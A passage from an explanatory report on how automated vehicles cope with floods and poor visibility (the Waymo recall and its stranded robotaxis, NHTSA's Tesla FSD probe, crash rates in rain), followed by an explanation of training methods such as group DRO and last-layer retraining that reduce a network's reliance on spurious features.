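A perception error may still have contributed, because the water's surface hides the road and a car can detect water without measuring its depth. A small difference in depth can determine whether the car floats. A car that weighs 2.2 tonnes and covers 9 square metres, treated as a watertight box, floats once the water rises about 24 cm above its underside.

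Suppose the software scores the harm of driving into deep water at 100, and the harm of stopping in a fast lane, where another vehicle might hit the car from behind, at 5. Stopping is then better whenever the chance of deep water is above 5%. A car that estimated the chance at 3% would slow down and carry on, as the Waymo did. The mistake could be in the harm scores, which would make it a faulty response, or in the 3% estimate, which would make it faulty perception. Waymo has not said that its software works this way, but the example may explain why the recall concerns only faster roads, where stopping is more dangerous.

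Waymo left the form's cause field blank. It also did not report the car's estimate of the water's depth or how far away the car was when it detected the water. A car travelling at 40 mph and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a moderate rate for a wet road, needs about 32 metres to stop. If the car detected the water from less than that distance, it could not have stopped in time whatever the software decided. Waymo could check this distance in the car's logs.

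### The recall

Waymo's safety board decided on 24 April to recall 3,791 vehicles, all owned by Waymo. On the day of the accident, the company had already added weather-related restrictions on driving and altered the cars' maps to keep them away from faster roads that were likely to flood. Nothing in the recall report indicates that this interim remedy changed what a car does once it reaches water.

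The permanent remedy was still in development. NHTSA marked the filing "Remedy Not Supplied" in its 11 May acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and required Waymo to submit an amended report. It is unclear whether Waymo has done so. After further floods in November, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) mentioned the added restrictions and the company's work on software safeguards, but no finished remedy.

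A finished remedy for flooded roads would help to identify the cause of the failures. Waymo issued another recall because its cars had been entering construction zones on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company listed software changes that improved the recognition of those zones, gave them priority over other hazards and made the cars slow down near them. Waymo had therefore found something to correct in both how the cars perceived the zones and how they responded. A similar list for flooded roads would show whether engineers had changed how the cars detect water, estimate its depth or decide to stop.

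Waymo called the recall voluntary and said it had found "an area of improvement". IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) prints the full statement, in which the company also said it provides more than half a million trips a week in some of the country's most challenging driving environments. The flood incidents are few compared with that total, but most of those trips took place on dry or merely wet roads, so the total is little evidence of how the cars handle floods.

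### Atlanta and the six-city suspension

All the recalled cars had the interim restrictions by the end of 20 April, but a month later Waymos drove into floodwater in Atlanta. On 20 May, Rachael Knudsen, a reporter for the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, rode in one that drove through flooded roads several times before leaving her stranded, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Footage described in Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) shows another stopped in water almost up to its headlights.

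Waymo then suspended its service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin. It told AccuWeather that its cars can drive in heavy rain and that it may pause them "out of an abundance of caution" when rain is intense or flash floods are possible.

The interim restrictions could have failed in Atlanta for at least two reasons. Keeping cars away from floods requires predicting where water will collect, and a blocked drain can flood a street that no map marks as risky. The restrictions also concerned faster roads. The press reports do not give the speed limits on the Atlanta streets, but if they were low, the restrictions may never have applied there.

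The cause in Atlanta is less certain than in San Antonio because the press accounts do not establish whether the cars detected the water. If they did, the faulty response from San Antonio probably recurred. If not, the networks may have been trained on too few examples of flooded streets, or the sensors may have recorded too little to distinguish deep water from a wet road. A shortage of training examples is plausible because flooded streets are rare, but the accounts do not describe the training data.

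### Cars that stopped in San Francisco

On 18 November 2026, 2.31 inches of rain fell on central San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918 and almost as much as the city usually gets in all of November. Waymo had followed the forecast and put fewer cars on the road, a spokesperson said, and it suspended the service shortly after 11 a.m. At least five of its cars still got stuck in flooded streets, according to the mayor, Daniel Lurie. These details come from Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026).

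One car stopped at the junction of Oak Street and Cole Street, in the lane with the shallowest water, and blocked traffic. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes another as disabled on a flooded stretch of Bayshore Boulevard. A passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, said that her car stopped at a flooded junction and that the company's remote operators took half an hour to move it to the right-hand lane.

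Some of these failures look like the reverse of the one in San Antonio. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) mentions a Waymo that stopped in a flooded crosswalk while other cars drove around it and suggests the robotaxis were "unable (or unwilling)" to go through water. In the example above, raising the penalty for entering deep water from 100 to 500 would lower the threshold for stopping from 5% to 1%. The car would then be less likely to drive into a flood but more likely to stop for a shallow puddle. Waymo may have made such a change after April, but the reports do not establish this. Some of the cars may instead have stalled because water damaged them.

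An earlier incident gives some further evidence of a problem with how the cars respond to unusual situations. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymos standing in junctions, with no flood involved. In both cases, the cars stopped where they were and blocked other traffic, whereas a human driver in doubt would more often pull over or turn round.

Waymo resumed service the day after the November storm but suspended it again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, this time before the next storms arrived. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote. The Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo's new Ojai taxis are built to handle bad conditions better. For now, Waymo mainly protects against floods by suspending service when it expects them, which depends on accurate forecasts and leaves passengers without rides during storms.

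The day before the first San Francisco storm, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because of incidents involving construction sites and emergency vehicles, not because of the weather.

### Tesla's system for detecting poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

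The system has to recognise that the view is degraded, decide that the problem is serious enough, and issue a warning that the driver will notice, all in time for the driver to react. NHTSA has asked Tesla for training data and cut-off points for two updates, which implies that the system includes a trained classifier. A low cut-off would produce warnings or sudden braking on clear roads, while a high one would produce late warnings or none.

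At 65 mph, a warning would have to come roughly four seconds before the car reached a stationary obstacle for the driver to stop in time. The car covers 58 metres in the two seconds that a driver might need to look up and press the brake, and another 60 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared.

NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes, and later identified nine, one of them fatal. The agency reported its findings in March 2026 in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*. In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

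Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened and started work on an improved detection system the next day, 28 June 2024. It estimated that the update "may have affected" only three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. Even in those three, an earlier warning might not have prevented the collision.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency was concerned about the updated system as well as the original, and its staff would also analyse six more recent incidents. It did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

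There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it examined. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla may also receive no data from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's communication equipment.

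### Why the Tesla case is not about rain

The reduced-visibility conditions NHTSA names are glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. A footnote explains that windscreen wipers may clear general rain and headlights may deal with darkness. Citing the nine crashes as failures in rain therefore misreads the investigation.

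Information lost at the sensor is a likely cause of crashes like these in poor conditions, because glare can overwhelm a camera and fog can hide a vehicle. But Tesla says that a method it calls direct photon counting eliminates the loss of performance in glare. If that is true and the method is only software, the cameras were already recording enough information in glare, and later processing discarded it.

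The missing warnings are a second fault. A driver who knew that the cameras could not see might have braked in time, even if no software could have found the vehicle ahead. Several of the agency's questions would help to separate the possible causes:

| What NHTSA asked Tesla to provide | What the answer could help to establish |
|---|---|
| The number of training, validation and test examples with fog, glare or dust | Whether the warning system saw too few examples of these conditions |
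| The greatest distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | How much each condition shortens FSD's view |
| Whether direct photon counting would have improved detection in each crash | Whether the cameras had received usable information |
| The time from the first sign of poor visibility to its recognition, and from there to a warning | Whether the system recognised the problem late or was slow to warn |
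| The reasons for a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime | Whether drivers could have missed a warning that did appear |

NHTSA also wants the material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests somebody at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the contents are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) goes too far in concluding that the document almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects what cameras miss.

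There is reason to expect radar to help with the warnings as well as with detection. When dust hides a lorry, a camera may produce a picture much like one of an empty road, and a camera-only system has nothing else to compare it with. A radar echo from the lorry would conflict with that picture. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Electrek's editor that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but that no such radar existed when Tesla chose to rely on cameras alone. He argued that ordinary radar adds more noise than information and makes the car less safe. The editor disputes this and says that high-resolution radar is now widely available. Nobody has published a test of the nine crash scenes with and without it.

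Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video that described it struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether these statements imply that the system is more capable than it is. A driver who believes them has less reason to watch the road. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) points out that people also tend to become less vigilant when a car handles routine driving smoothly. A system that works well on most days may therefore leave its driver less prepared when it fails.

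An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on the individual crashes and on "Radar Saves Us". In October, Digital Trends reported that the investigation was still under way.

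### Are automated cars more likely to crash in rain?

Neither the Waymo recall report nor NHTSA's Tesla documents identify a crash caused by falling rain blinding a car's sensors. The closest evidence is the American Automobile Association's test with water on the windscreen, in which ordinary cars with automatic braking hit a stopped vehicle in up to a third of runs. This controlled test revealed a weakness, but crash rates would be needed to determine how often it matters on the road.

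The crash counts available so far are too small and incomplete to show whether driverless cars crash more often in rain. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) analysed crashes of driverless cars in California and found that 2.8% happened in rain and 91.7% in clear weather. The percentages imply about 145 crashes in all, about four of them in rain. The study could not calculate crash rates from these shares because it had no data on what proportion of the cars' driving was in rain.

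Let c be the share of crashes that happen in rain and m the share of miles driven in rain. The crash rate in rain, relative to the rate at other times, is

(c / m) ÷ ((1 − c) / (1 − m))

Only four of the crashes, or 2.8%, happened in rain. The cars would have been nearly three times as likely to crash per mile in rain as in dry weather if 1% of their miles were rainy, equally likely if 2.8% were, and about half as likely if 5% were. Any of these is possible, because California is dry for much of the year and companies may have kept their cars in on wet days. With so few crashes, chance could also have halved or doubled the count. The driverless car was stationary in half of all the crashes, so rain could have contributed by affecting the other driver.

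Waymo's overall record is much better documented. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues compared 7.1 million miles of its driverless operation with human benchmarks. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that they found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile. Another comparison, based on insurance claims, also found large reductions.

Even if Waymo avoids the worst weather and human drivers do not, this can explain only a little of the difference in their crash rates. Suppose that 6% of human driving takes place in rain but accounts for 12% of human crashes. Leaving out all driving in rain would lower the human crash rate by only about 6%, far less than the reductions that Kusano and colleagues found.

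A self-driving car can have a good average safety record and still perform poorly in rain. If a company drove 3% of its miles in rain and crashed five times as often there as on dry roads, its overall crash rate would be only 12% higher than its dry-road rate. An 80% advantage over human drivers would easily hide that increase, just as an average over all faces can hide a high error rate for one group.

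Some evidence suggests that conditions do matter. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* also cites a study that compared crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles in similar circumstances. Automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash in most scenarios, but 5.25 times the odds at dawn or dusk and almost twice the odds when turning. Low sun and poor light may partly explain the dawn and dusk result, but that result concerns light rather than rain. It also can't be applied directly to Waymo, because the study combined driverless cars with ones that only assist a driver.

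Crash rates also leave out most of the flood incidents. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or property. By that definition, a robotaxi that stands in a flooded junction for half an hour has not crashed, even if it blocks an ambulance. To measure performance in rain, companies would need to publish mileage by rainfall intensity, along with the crashes, strandings and remote interventions at each level.

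## Which changes to training reduce reliance on irrelevant features?

Several changes to training can make a network rely less on a spurious feature. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits in which few blond people are men, the best raise accuracy on blond men from under 50% to almost 90%. Most work only if someone already knows which feature is spurious and has labelled at least some examples by it. The usual methods for reducing overfitting, used on their own, can make a network rely more on the spurious feature.

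### How average loss neglects a small group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. In the example with cows and camels, 950 of the 1,000 photographs had the usual background and 50 were exceptions. Once the model had come to rely on the background, its loss was about 0.05 on each ordinary photograph and 3.00 on each exception. The average was

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.00 ≈ 0.20

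Suppose another model classifies animals by shape, which it sometimes misreads, and has a loss of 0.30 on both kinds of photograph. Ordinary training favours the background model, although its loss on the exceptions is ten times the shape model's. If the two kinds of photograph counted equally, the background model's average loss would be 1.53 and the shape model's 0.30, so training would favour the shape model.

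Most of the methods below divide the examples into groups, usually one for each combination of correct label and spurious feature. Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto landscapes, has four groups because each of its two types of bird appears on both land and water.

### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a number that is larger for rarer groups. In the cow example, each exception would count 19 times as much as an ordinary photograph. Resampling has a similar effect by drawing examples from every group equally often. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show waterbirds on land. If a quarter of the draws come from that group, each of the 56 images appears about 21 times in 4,795 draws, instead of about once.

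Repeating 56 images adds no new birds, and a large network can memorise the images. Their loss is then close to zero, so multiplying it by 21 hardly changes it. Reweighting therefore does little for a network large enough to fit every training example, unless regularisation stops it from doing so.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) combined resampling with early stopping and a tuned amount of weight decay. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA, but fell from 66.4% to 64.8% on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature in MultiNLI is words such as "never", which many of the contradictions contain. Resampling apparently put so much emphasis on one rare group that the network did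 poorly on others.

A cruder option is to discard examples until all groups are the same size. For Waterbirds, that leaves 224 of 4,795 images. Even so, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA with this method. So few images are probably enough only because the network has already learned general visual features from a much larger dataset.

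Balancing the classes instead of the groups requires only class labels. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) notes that this can also improve accuracy on neglected groups. It helps when the neglected group belongs to a rare class, as blond men do in CelebA. It would not help with the cows and camels, because the training set already has 500 of each.

### Group DRO

Reweighting fixes the weights in advance. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts them during training according to which group the network is currently handling worst. Let θ stand for all the network's weights and L_g(θ) for its average loss on the training examples in group g. The objective is

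min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Each group has a weight q_g, and the group weights add up to 1. A training step first raises the weights of the groups with high loss:

new q_g = q_g × exp(η × L_g) / Σ_h [q_h × exp(η × L_h)]

where η sets how fast the weights change. It then takes an ordinary gradient step, in which each group counts in proportion to its new weight. The published algorithm estimates the losses from small random batches.

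Suppose a programmer switches to group DRO after the cow model has learned to rely on the background. The group weights start at 0.5 each, η is 0.1, and the losses are 0.05 on ordinary photographs and 3.00 on exceptions. The update multiplies the first weight by exp(0.005) = 1.005 and the second by exp(0.3) = 1.350. Dividing by the total gives new weights of 0.43 and 0.57.

In ordinary training, the upward pushes of 0.05 from each ordinary photograph and the downward pushes of 0.95 from each exception cancel out. Under group DRO the net push on the background weight is

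0.43 × 0.05 − 0.57 × 0.95 = −0.52

One training step of size 1 lowers the background weight from 2.94 to 2.42. The push towards using the animal's shape becomes about six times as strong. Training now moves away from the shortcut because the larger of the two losses is lowest when the background weight is zero. Any other value makes one group worse off.

With early stopping and tuned weight decay, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. It outperformed resampling on all three, by 13 percentage points on MultiNLI. Fixed weights cannot always match group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a two-example case in which the lowest achievable worst loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0. Group DRO takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

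### Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

Group DRO can fail for the same reason as reweighting. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so the method has nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues found that their networks did this under standard settings. To prevent it, they tried making weight decay at least a thousand times stronger and, separately, stopping after a single pass through the training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

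| Regularisation | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Very early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA only with strong regularisation. On Waterbirds it also helped under standard settings, though less. Under ordinary training, strong regularisation lowered worst-group accuracy on both datasets, because when a network can no longer fit every example, misclassifying a tiny group adds the least to the average loss. Average accuracy on Waterbirds was still 95.7% with strong weight decay, so a developer who looked only at the average would not have noticed that accuracy on the worst group had fallen to 21.3%.

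Overfitting and reliance on a shortcut need separate remedies here. Regularisation narrows the generalisation gap within each group, while group DRO makes the network fit the small groups. Weight decay did not help on MultiNLI, but early stopping, another form of regularisation, did.

The network can still overfit small groups. With strong weight decay, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 4, the network did better on the small groups and worse on the large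 ones.

The method also needs a group label for every training example, though the labels need not be perfect. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced sex in the group labels with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, making 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. But wearing lipstick is closely related to sex in these pictures, so the test does not show what happens when developers miss the spurious feature altogether.

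### Just Train Twice

Labelling every example by group is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to avoid this. The method trains a network in the ordinary way for a limited time and lists the training examples that the network gets wrong. It then trains a new network on a dataset with several copies of each listed example and one copy of every other example.

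In the cow example, the first model relies on the background early in training, so it misclassifies exactly the 50 exceptions. Including each of them 19 times in the new model's training set gives it 950 exceptions and 950 ordinary photographs, and nobody has to label the backgrounds. If the first model trains for too long, it starts to classify the exceptions correctly, either by learning the shape or by memorising them, and the list of its errors no longer identifies them.

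Real lists also include many images from other groups. On Waterbirds, the list included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of it, which was still 16 times their share of the training set. Replacing every listed image with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, so the mix of groups on the list matters, not the particular images. Mislabelled images could be a problem, because a good network would disagree with their labels and the method would then copy them too.

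Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI, and from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are correlated with the label "toxic". On average, this closed three-quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. However, Liu and colleagues note that balancing the toxic and non-toxic comments in CivilComments worked about as well as group DRO.

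The method still needs some group labels. Liu and colleagues chose how long to train the first network and how many copies to make by finding the settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, worse than well-tuned ordinary training. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation images were enough to reach 86.9%, but half as many gave only 76.0%.

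### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson asked whether networks that rely on a shortcut have also learned the relevant features. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different proportions of birds on atypical backgrounds, then tested them on ordinary images and on images of the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
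|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network trained only on images in which each type of bird appeared against its usual background recognised birds on a plain grey background almost as well as a network trained on balanced data. It had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

Deep feature reweighting keeps the trained network and replaces only the last layer, which turns the network's features into an answer. Developers train the new layer on a small set of images in which all groups are equally common. This takes minutes on one graphics processor, and they have only one setting to tune, the strength of a penalty that reduces the layer's reliance on unhelpful features.

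The last layer should be retrained on images the network has not trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training images gave worse results, probably because the network had memorised the exceptions to the spurious correlation. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) applies this idea by splitting the training set into one part for learning the features and another for retraining the last layer. This method consistently performed about as well as group DRO or better.

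The table compares worst-group accuracy across methods. The resampling row comes from Sagawa and colleagues. The other rows come from Kirichenko and colleagues, who took some of the figures from earlier papers.

| Method | Where it needs group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Resampling | Training and validation | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% | – |
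| Discarding examples | Training and validation | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | – |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation, where it also trains the layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Despite these gains, last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, with each group weighted by its share of the training set. If the examples in use have the same mix as the training set, the background is a helpful clue, and removing it causes more errors overall. For this reason, Ye and colleagues ask whether eliminating spurious correlations is always a good strategy. It may not be for recognizing cows on grass, but in a pedestrian detector, a few more errors on easy scenes might be worth accepting in return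 for far fewer on a rare and dangerous one.

The results also qualify the theory of gradient starvation, in which an easy feature keeps a network from learning a harder one. A network's internal layers can represent a feature that has little influence on the network's answers. The Waterbirds experiments overstate how often this happens, because their networks were already trained on ImageNet. So Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on vertically stacked pairs of images. The upper image was a handwritten 0 or 1, the shortcut, and the lower one was harder to classify.

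When the upper and lower images always agreed in training, the networks ignored the lower image and scored 0% on mismatched pairs. Retraining the last layer still recovered high accuracy when the lower image was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When as few as 1% of the training pairs were mismatched, retraining worked in every case. Last-layer retraining is therefore most likely to fail when the shortcut always predicts the label in training and the real feature is much harder to learn.

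### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to exclude spurious features without anyone having to name them. It needs training data from several environments, such as different hospitals or cities, in which the spurious correlation varies in strength. It then looks for features on which a single final classifier is the best possible in every environment:

minimise Σ_e L_e(w, Φ), where w must be the best classifier on features Φ in every environment e

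In the coloured digits example, colour matched the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other. The best weight for a classifier that uses only colour is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the first part and log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the second, so no single weight is best in both. The digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time in both parts, so the best weight for shape is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in each. Requiring the same classifier to be best in both parts therefore rules out colour but allows shape. This requirement is too hard to enforce exactly for a large network, so programmers usually add a penalty to the loss that grows as the shared classifier departs from the best one for each part.

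Colour would also have passed IRM's test if it had matched the label 90% of the time in both parts of the training data. IRM can fail through overfitting too. A network that has memorised every training example has zero loss in every part of the data, so its classifier counts as the best in each part, whichever features it uses.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested how well methods of this general kind prepare a network for data from a new source, comparing nine training methods on seven datasets under the same conditions. Ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the best published results on all seven datasets.

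"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that a training method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings. A developer who tries many settings and keeps the one that does best on data from the new source is using information that would not be available before deployment. Some of the advantage that earlier papers claimed over ordinary training may have come from choosing settings this way, or from comparing against a weaker version of ordinary training.

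This finding is consistent with the gains on Waterbirds, because the group DRO training data included examples of all four groups, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested networks on sources that were absent from training. Rebalancing groups that developers know about is easier than preparing for conditions they have not seen.

### Correcting a network with few examples

Some newer methods use explanations of a network's answers to correct its reliance on shortcuts, which is also called "Clever Hans" behaviour. The name comes from a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's body language, according to the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

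*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared three such methods with group DRO and last-layer retraining, using little data and very strong correlations, as might be found in medicine. In one dataset, the task was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, and most smiling faces had a bolder watermark.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation makes a small change to an image that flips the network's answer. If making a watermark bolder changes the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the changed image can go into the training set with its correct label, "not smiling". The network then has an example that contradicts its use of the watermark as a sign of smiling.

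The other two methods work on the numbers inside the network. They first find the direction v in which those numbers differ between images with and without the watermark. One method then sets every image to a neutral value in that direction:

a′ = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

where a is the list of numbers for one image, v has length 1, and z is the average list for images without the watermark. If a = (3, 5), v = (1, 0) and the first number in z is 0.2, the result is (0.2, 5). This is cheap, but it also erases any useful information that lies in the same direction. The remaining method retrains the network with a penalty for responding to changes along v.

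The three methods based on explanations generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation improved results most consistently and was the only one of the five methods that needed no group labels. For the other four, Delzer and Bender tried both true labels and labels from an automatic tool that clusters heatmaps. The tool worked poorly on complex features and very small groups.

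Choosing settings was also a problem. Waterbirds has a validation set in which each type of bird appears equally often on land and water, and Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would be harder without it. Delzer and Bender's validation sets had the same imbalance as their training data. If such a set contains five examples of the rare group, one extra error changes the measured worst-group accuracy by 20 percentage points, so a developer may choose the wrong settings by chance. High scores on benchmarks with ample validation data are therefore weak evidence of how these methods would perform on a small medical dataset.

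### Training for rain and darkness

The methods described so far mostly change how much weight training gives to the examples developers already have. A driving dataset may contain almost no rain, and weighting cannot make up for missing examples. Developers can add artificial rain to clear photographs, collect and label real rainy ones, or use domain adaptation, which trains a model on labelled clear images and unlabelled rainy ones.

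A program can add artificial rain to street photographs by drawing streaks and blur over them. The photographs don't need new labels, because the pedestrians are still in the same places. But the network learns to handle the program's rain, which may lack the reflections from a wet road or the smear of a drop on the lens. It might even learn to recognise the artificial streaks.

A broader form of augmentation changes the style of whole images. Training on repainted street scenes, for example, made Michaelis and colleagues' detector more accurate in simulated fog. Kirichenko and colleagues report a network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs with artificial distortions, including snow and fog. Ordinary training gave 39.8% accuracy. Training the whole network on both ordinary and restyled images gave 45.7%, but retraining only the last layer on the same mixture gave 40.7%. Classifying distorted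 images seems to require different features, not just different weights on the existing ones, so last-layer retraining, the remedy for shortcuts that takes the least computation, probably works poorly for weather.

Domain adaptation often uses a helper network that tries to tell from the main network's features whether an image shows clear weather or rain. The main network trains to detect objects and at the same time to make the helper fail:

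loss = detection loss on labelled clear images − λ × the helper's loss

If the helper network can no longer tell whether features came from clear or rainy images, features learned in clear weather should also work in rain. This can fail when the scenes differ as well as the weather. For example, 30% of clear images might contain a pedestrian but only 10% of rainy ones, because people stay indoors. A network whose features look the same in both conditions will report pedestrians equally often in both, so its error rates in the two conditions must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

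Real labelled images avoid these problems but are expensive. The networks that Sakaridis and colleagues tested needed them to reach high accuracy. Training on real data also cannot restore information that the sensors never recorded, which may be one reason why most of the K-Radar networks still did worse in rain after training on bad weather.

### Making face recognition more equal

In face recognition, developers can adjust training to try to spread out one group's crowded embeddings. They train many networks with a margin, which requires a photograph to be more similar to the right person than to anyone else by at least a set amount. They can set a larger margin for a group whose faces the network tends to confuse. They can also fine-tune an existing network by training it further on more faces from that group.

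A different approach adds a penalty for unequal losses. Liu and colleagues point out that much of the research on fairness aims to equalise the loss across groups, while group DRO aims to lower the highest loss. Suppose that a network has a loss of 0.2 for one group and 0.6 for another. Raising the first loss to 0.55 would nearly eliminate the gap without helping either group. A strong enough penalty would favour this change, but group DRO would not, because the highest loss would still be 0.6.

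Changes to training can improve accuracy for one group without reducing it much for others. When Gwilliam and colleagues increased the share of African faces in a balanced training set, accuracy rose far more on African faces than it fell on Caucasian ones. General improvements can also narrow the gaps between groups, as Albiero and colleagues found with a margin loss that treated everyone the same.

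Group DRO's high scores on CelebA do not carry over directly to face recognition. The CelebA task is to sort faces into two hair-colour classes, whereas a face recognition network has to distinguish people who were not in its training data. The network may also fit its training faces almost perfectly for every group, which would leave group DRO with little to correct, as happened on CelebA without strong regularisation.

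### Large pretrained models and use outside benchmarks

Tuning group DRO requires training the model several times, which may be impractical for a very large model, so last-layer retraining is more attractive. Kirichenko and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The model came to rely more on shape and less on texture, and it did better on distorted photographs but not on drawings and other artistic versions of the objects. They also cite later work that found features from ordinary training to be about as useful as those from group DRO. If that holds for larger models, developers can mostly keep ordinary training as it is and retrain only the last layer.

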